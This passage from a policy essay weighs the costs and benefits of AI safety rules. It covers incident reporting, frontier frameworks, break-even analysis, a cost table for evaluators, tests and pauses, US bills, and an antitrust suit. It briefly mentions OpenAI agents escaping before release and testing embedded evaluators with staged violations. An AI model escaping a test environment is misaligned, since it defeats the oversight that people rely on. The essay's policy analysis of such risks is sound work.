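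Reporting deadlines could provide better evidence. The EU's AI Act gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident with the most advanced models, and two days for the worst, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers could test whether the law changes behaviour by measuring whether the time between an incident and its report falls once regulators start to enforce the deadlines. Unlike the number of incidents, this delay wouldn't rise just because companies looked harder for them. Researchers would need to measure from the day of the incident, because a company that didn't look for incidents could still meet every deadline counted from the day of discovery.

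### Whether frameworks change companies' decisions

A framework lowers risk only if it changes what a company does, and written policies are weak evidence of that. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on assessing systemic risk, handling critical incidents and reporting them to outsiders, all subjects that the new laws in California and the EU cover. The laws may well have changed what companies write down, but this does not show that they have changed which models companies release or when.

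Anthropic's record is ambiguous evidence that safety rules improve outcomes. Anthropic restricted Mythos, a finished model, because its safeguards were too weak, which is the kind of decision a framework is meant to produce. But it might have done the same without a written policy, to protect its reputation or avoid blame for an attack. Its postponement of pretraining in November is also ambiguous, because its policy now rarely requires a delay. The policy used to be stricter, and even perfect compliance is weak evidence that rules work if a company can rewrite them before they require a hard choice.

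Better evidence would require a record of the company's plans from before it knew the test results. Before each round of tests, the company could give an outside auditor a sealed note listing its intended release date, its planned safeguards and the results that would change its mind. If, over 20 releases, the company changed its plans for six of the eight models that crossed a danger threshold but only one of the 12 that didn't, the tests would seem to have affected its decisions. But the models that crossed the threshold would also be more capable, and the company might have been more careful with them anyway. Comparing models just above the threshold with models just below it would deal with much of that problem.

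The auditor would have to watch for companies that adjust a model or a test until the result falls just below the threshold. A cluster of results just below it would show that the framework was changing behaviour, but not as intended. A single company launches too few frontier models for a reliable comparison, so several companies would have to keep such records for years.

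## Why safety proposals should state their costs

Evidence about whether a safety rule works comes only after it takes effect, sometimes years later, but its sponsors can estimate much earlier how long it will delay AI and who will lose from the delay. Without those estimates, nobody can compare the rule with one that would cause less delay or smaller losses.

Suppose one rule delays superintelligence by 12 months and cuts catastrophe risk from 20% to 19%, while another delays it by two months and cuts the risk to 19.2%. On safety alone, the first is better. But for people alive today, each month of delay has to cut a risk of that size by about 0.045 percentage points to break even. Both rules meet that threshold compared with doing nothing. However, the first rule's ten extra months would have to cut the risk by a further 0.45 points, and they cut it by only 0.2, so the second rule is the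 better choice.

Knowing a rule's cost also helps people decide when to end it. If a reporting duty costs almost nothing, keeping it after it stops being useful does little harm. A pause adds costs every month, so its supporters should be able to say what evidence would justify another month.

The people who propose a delay may not be the ones it harms. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow down. A rule that slows all companies equally could protect the leader's position. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its 14-day wait and its postponed training run. This is weak evidence, since the shares had fallen the week before. Still, investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost them much, and a share price doesn't reflect what patients and users lose.

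### Whether counting costs favours inaction

Some effects of a safety rule are much easier to measure than others. A company knows what it pays its auditors, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a rule averted, and a hurried reader may assume that a benefit with no figure attached is zero.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes this bias in debates about evidence. Most of AI's effects on society are hard to predict in a laboratory, so a government that relies on existing evidence will neglect whatever is hard to study. It will also neglect whatever has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

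They also warn that demands for evidence can delay action. In the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries cast doubt on the science and called for more proof before anyone acted. AI companies could do the same with cost estimates. They hold most of the data on what a rule would cost them, and they could release it slowly or exaggerate the burden.

Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. Not knowing the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass a process rule, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. If a registration rule covers a company it shouldn't, that company does some unnecessary paperwork. They say governments would need careful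 cost-benefit analysis for a rule that would stop companies from deploying certain models.

Their argument therefore supports including a statement of costs in a proposal for a pause, but only a very short one in a proposal for incident reporting. It is less helpful for rules in between. A mandatory test, for example, is a process rule by their definition, but it can delay a model for weeks.

Many researchers who favour evidence-based policy also want tests before release and reports of harm afterwards, because both produce evidence. They propose agreeing in advance which findings would trigger which responses, so that people who disagree about what the evidence will show can still agree on what to do about it. A government can use the same approach to decide when to drop a rule.

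A duty to state costs would do harm if it delayed urgent action. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting a regulator stop a dangerous model first and publish the costs within, say, 60 days.

### Break-even analysis

American regulators already have a method for weighing benefits they can't quantify. Under Circular A-4, federal guidance first issued in 2003, they ask how small a rule's benefits could be before it did more harm than good, then judge whether the rule is likely to produce at least that much benefit.

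In 2012, the Justice Department estimated that its standards to prevent sexual abuse in prisons would cost about $470 million a year and would break even if they spared about 1,700 people a year, out of more than 200,000 victims. Officials then had only to judge whether a fall of less than 1% was realistic, rather than predict how many assaults the standards would prevent. The Department of Homeland Security has used the same method for rules against terrorism, calculating how many attacks a rule would have to stop to break even.

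For an AI rule that costs money but delays nothing, the calculation could go like this:

1. The rule costs $50 million a year.
2. A catastrophe would kill 340 million Americans. At the usual $10 million a life, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion.
3. Dividing the cost by the loss gives about one in 68 million, the fall in each year's catastrophe risk that would justify the rule.
4. The regulator judges whether the rule plausibly achieves that.

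The last step is much harder here than it was for prisons, because the Justice Department had surveys of victims and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. The stakes are also so large that almost any cheap rule passes the break-even test. A law that made companies spend $50 million a year painting their data centres green would break even with the same tiny reduction in risk, and an advocate could claim that nobody can rule that reduction out. So a cheap rule still needs a believable account of how it would prevent harm. Break-even analysis is more useful for expensive rules, where the required reduction is large enough to argue about.

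### Very bad tails and unknown odds

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman raised a problem with weighing costs against expected losses. An expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If the probabilities fall too slowly as the losses grow, the sum may have no limit, and no finite cost of preventing the losses would then be too high.

Suppose a loss of $1 trillion has a 10% chance, and each tenfold larger loss is only five times less likely. The first loss adds $0.1 trillion to the expected total, the next adds $0.2 trillion, the next $0.4 trillion, and the total grows without limit. If each tenfold larger loss were 20 times less likely, the additions would halve at every step and the total would stay below $0.2 trillion. Weitzman argued that people can't learn from limited data how fast the probabilities of extreme warming fall,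 and the same is true of extreme losses from AI.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the result depends on special assumptions, including a loss that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Valuing each life at $10 million limits the loss, since the deaths of everyone on Earth would then amount to about $80 quadrillion. Stopping the example at $100 quadrillion gives an expected loss of $6.3 trillion. Half of this comes from the worst outcome, which has a probability of about one in 31,000. Nobody can measure a probability like that for AI, so a weaker form of Weitzman's point still holds, which is that an expected loss may be finite and still be mostly guesswork.

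This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of a rule's benefits, but not a reason to leave out its costs. If two rules would both prevent a loss too large to calculate, a government can't choose between them by comparing their benefits, but it may be able to by comparing their costs. Delay also carries some risk of catastrophe, since a pause might leave people without the medicine to stop an engineered pandemic, or let a dictatorship get to superintelligence first.

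Others would abandon expected values when nobody knows the probabilities and use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule would be paralysing if people applied it to every decision, since nearly any activity could end in disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, defended a limited use of it in a 2020 article. He thinks it can be rational when people can't assign probabilities, the worst case is catastrophic, and avoiding that outcome doesn't mean giving up extraordinarily large benefits.

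Nobody can check the last condition without an estimate of costs. Embedded evaluators would easily meet it, but a 40-year ban on a technology that might end most disease would not. People also probably know something about the odds, since Hinton and many other AI researchers have estimated them. Someone who dismisses all such estimates can use maximin for precautions that sacrifice little, but it gives little help with a pause, because both going ahead and stopping have catastrophic worst cases.

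### A cost account for three measures

A useful account of a proposal's costs can fit on a page. The table gives one for each of three measures, with rough assumptions where nobody has data. The break-even figures for the last two measures assume a 20% risk of catastrophe, count only people alive today, and treat any delay as a delay to superintelligence itself.

| Entry | Embedded evaluators | 30-day test before release | 12-month pause |
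|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Some companies would have them anyway | Companies would spend 20 days on such tests anyway | Companies would keep improving models at full speed |
| Length of delay | None intended | 10 days | 5 to 12 months, or longer if investors leave |
| What arrives later | Little, apart from some staff work | Public use of each new model | Every gain in frontier capability |
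| Who bears it | Companies, at about $50 million a year | Users who need the newest model | Patients and anyone who would gain from growth |
| Risk reduction needed to break even | One in 68 million a year | 0.015 percentage points | 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points |
| Expected risk reduction | Unknown, and none if nobody acts on the findings | Some for misuse, little for loss of control inside a company | From slightly below zero to well over 2 points |
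| Cheaper alternative | Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Tests during training, and early access for trusted users | A cap on compute for capability research |
| Finding that would end it | Evaluators miss most violations staged to test them | Testers find nearly all planted flaws within 10 days | Six months of research brings no improvement in secret audits |

The $50 million is based on ten evaluators at each of five companies, at $1 million per evaluator a year. A law would add less than that, because some of the spending would happen anyway. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord on superintelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety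 auditors.

The risk of leaks may matter more than evaluators' salaries. Each evaluator is another person who could leak a company's secrets, and a leak that gave a reckless rival six months' worth of research could do more harm than the whole programme costs. It is also hard to know when to end the programme. If evaluators find no violations for two years, they may be useless, or companies may be behaving better because someone is watching. Staging a few violations to see whether evaluators catch them would help show which is true.

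With the 30-day test, the delay stays at ten days no matter how many models a company releases, because the company can train its next model while testing the last. If AI would eventually prevent 10% of deaths and patients waited the full ten days, about 170,000 more people would die. Giving medical researchers early access could avoid most of that loss, so that option deserves serious attention. The test would also miss some dangers. OpenAI's agents escaped before release, so a rule about release would not have stopped them.

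Ending the test after a run of clean results would be a mistake. Even if testers found nothing after day ten in 20 models, the later days could still catch a serious flaw in one model out of seven. Planting known flaws would give an answer sooner, but those flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

The effective length of the pause is the hardest entry to estimate. If compute keeps growing, Gan's estimates imply that a 12-month pause would delay AI by only about five months because of the overhang. Controlling the restart would bring the delay closer to 12 months. If AI would eventually prevent 10% of deaths, a delay of five to 12 months would mean about 2.7 million to 6.2 million more deaths. The expected benefit is even less certain because it depends on how productive safety research is. The 2 points in the table are based on research a tenth as productive as in Gan's model.

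The sponsor of a pause might offer to make up for it by speeding up medicine elsewhere. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the approval process, and he suggests reforms such as replacing some animal tests with AI predictions once these work. Cutting a year from that process would cancel out a year's delay for patients. But governments could make the same reforms without a pause, so patients would still wait a year longer than they would with the reforms alone. The reforms reduce the delay caused by the pause only if they would not happen without it, for example because lawmakers will pass the two only as a package.

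### What AI laws and bills estimate

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its draft AI Act in 2021. For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants, the Commission expected suppliers to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. It expected users to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

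People could have a useful argument about the figures only because the Commission had shown how it calculated them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, used the figures to predict that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study behind the estimates answered that the highest figures applied only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work, and only to the small share of AI systems that counted as high-risk.

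However, these are compliance costs, which reflect little of what the public loses when a product arrives late. The assessment also came too early to cover frontier models in any detail. Negotiators added the duties for general-purpose models later, so the part of the Act that most resembles a safety framework passed without a comparable estimate.

Staff of California's legislature routinely analyse the fiscal effects of bills. Their analysis of Senate Bill 53 mainly covered what state agencies would spend, not what companies would pay or what users would lose. The omission matters little for this law, because most of its duties involve publishing and reporting, but it would matter much more for a law that could delay or prevent a model's release.

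All three main frontier AI bills before the US Congress would create that power. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards but would still let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others.

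*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announces the SAFE AI Act's outline, mentions civil penalties and emergency powers but gives no cost estimate. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills by the powers they create but give no figures for delay or expense. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, did address who would bear the costs. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its requirements varied with the size of the developer, and a sponsor said it would focus on the handful of companies developing the most advanced models.

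A bill without a cost estimate may still get one, because the Congressional Budget Office usually assesses bills only after a full committee has approved them. But its estimates cover the federal budget and what a bill makes companies spend, so they would leave out the harm to a patient who gets a treatment six months late.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the regulator could make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and keep to them. Nobody can estimate the cost of this power until the regulator proposes a number, because a limit that halved the rate for two years would put AI a year behind, while one set above the current rate would cause no delay. The Commerce Department would then ordinarily have to weigh the costs and benefits, as executive agencies do for their most important rules. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which leaves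 time for this analysis, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

In September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this will make subscriptions less valuable. The alleged agreement took shape mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it.

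Huamani (2026) writes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing its own progress for safety, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for one.

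The plaintiffs would first have to show that four public statements amount to an agreement. If they could, the companies might not be able to defend the agreement by pointing to its benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition was good for safety. Under that precedent, Congress has the job of weighing the dangers of AI against subscribers' losses, which is a good reason to slow AI by law rather than by private agreement.

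Subscribers' losses are probably a tiny part of the cost of delay. If 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 10% less to them for two months, they lose $40 million in total. At $10 million per American life, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills all Americans by one in 85 million would justify that loss. Patients who die waiting for a treatment would lose far more, but they would have no subscription to base a lawsuit on.

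### What acceleration would cost

People who want AI to go faster should likewise state the risks of speed. Andreessen's manifesto contains no estimate of how many people faster AI might kill. When Sacks said that "every month counts" in the race with China, he didn't say how much danger moving a month faster would add. Bostrom and Jones are exceptions, because their models measure the gains from speed and the risk of catastrophe on the same scale.

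Opponents of rules can also use the break-even figure to judge speeding up. If the risk starts at 20%, reaching superintelligence a month sooner helps people alive today only if it raises the risk by less than about 0.045 percentage points, or about 3.7 million expected deaths. A company that wanted to skip a month of safety work would have to argue that the work would have reduced the risk by less than that. The most optimistic accelerationists could argue this, since anyone who thinks the whole risk is below 0.045 percentage points must think a month of safety work would reduce it by less than that.

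The other entries also apply to an earlier release. The counterfactual is a later release with better safeguards. The company and its customers get many of the benefits, while people who never agreed to take part share the danger. A less risky alternative might be to spend more on running existing models for customers, which brings benefits forward without making any model more capable. An escape from a test environment or a failed audit could be the finding that should end the hurry.

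Governments rarely require AI developers to weigh the public costs and benefits of their decisions. American agencies have to weigh the costs of their major rules, but a company that decides to train a stronger model doesn't have to weigh the risk to everyone else. California's law requires developers to share their assessments of catastrophic risk, but not to compare that risk with what the public would gain from having the model now instead of a few months later.
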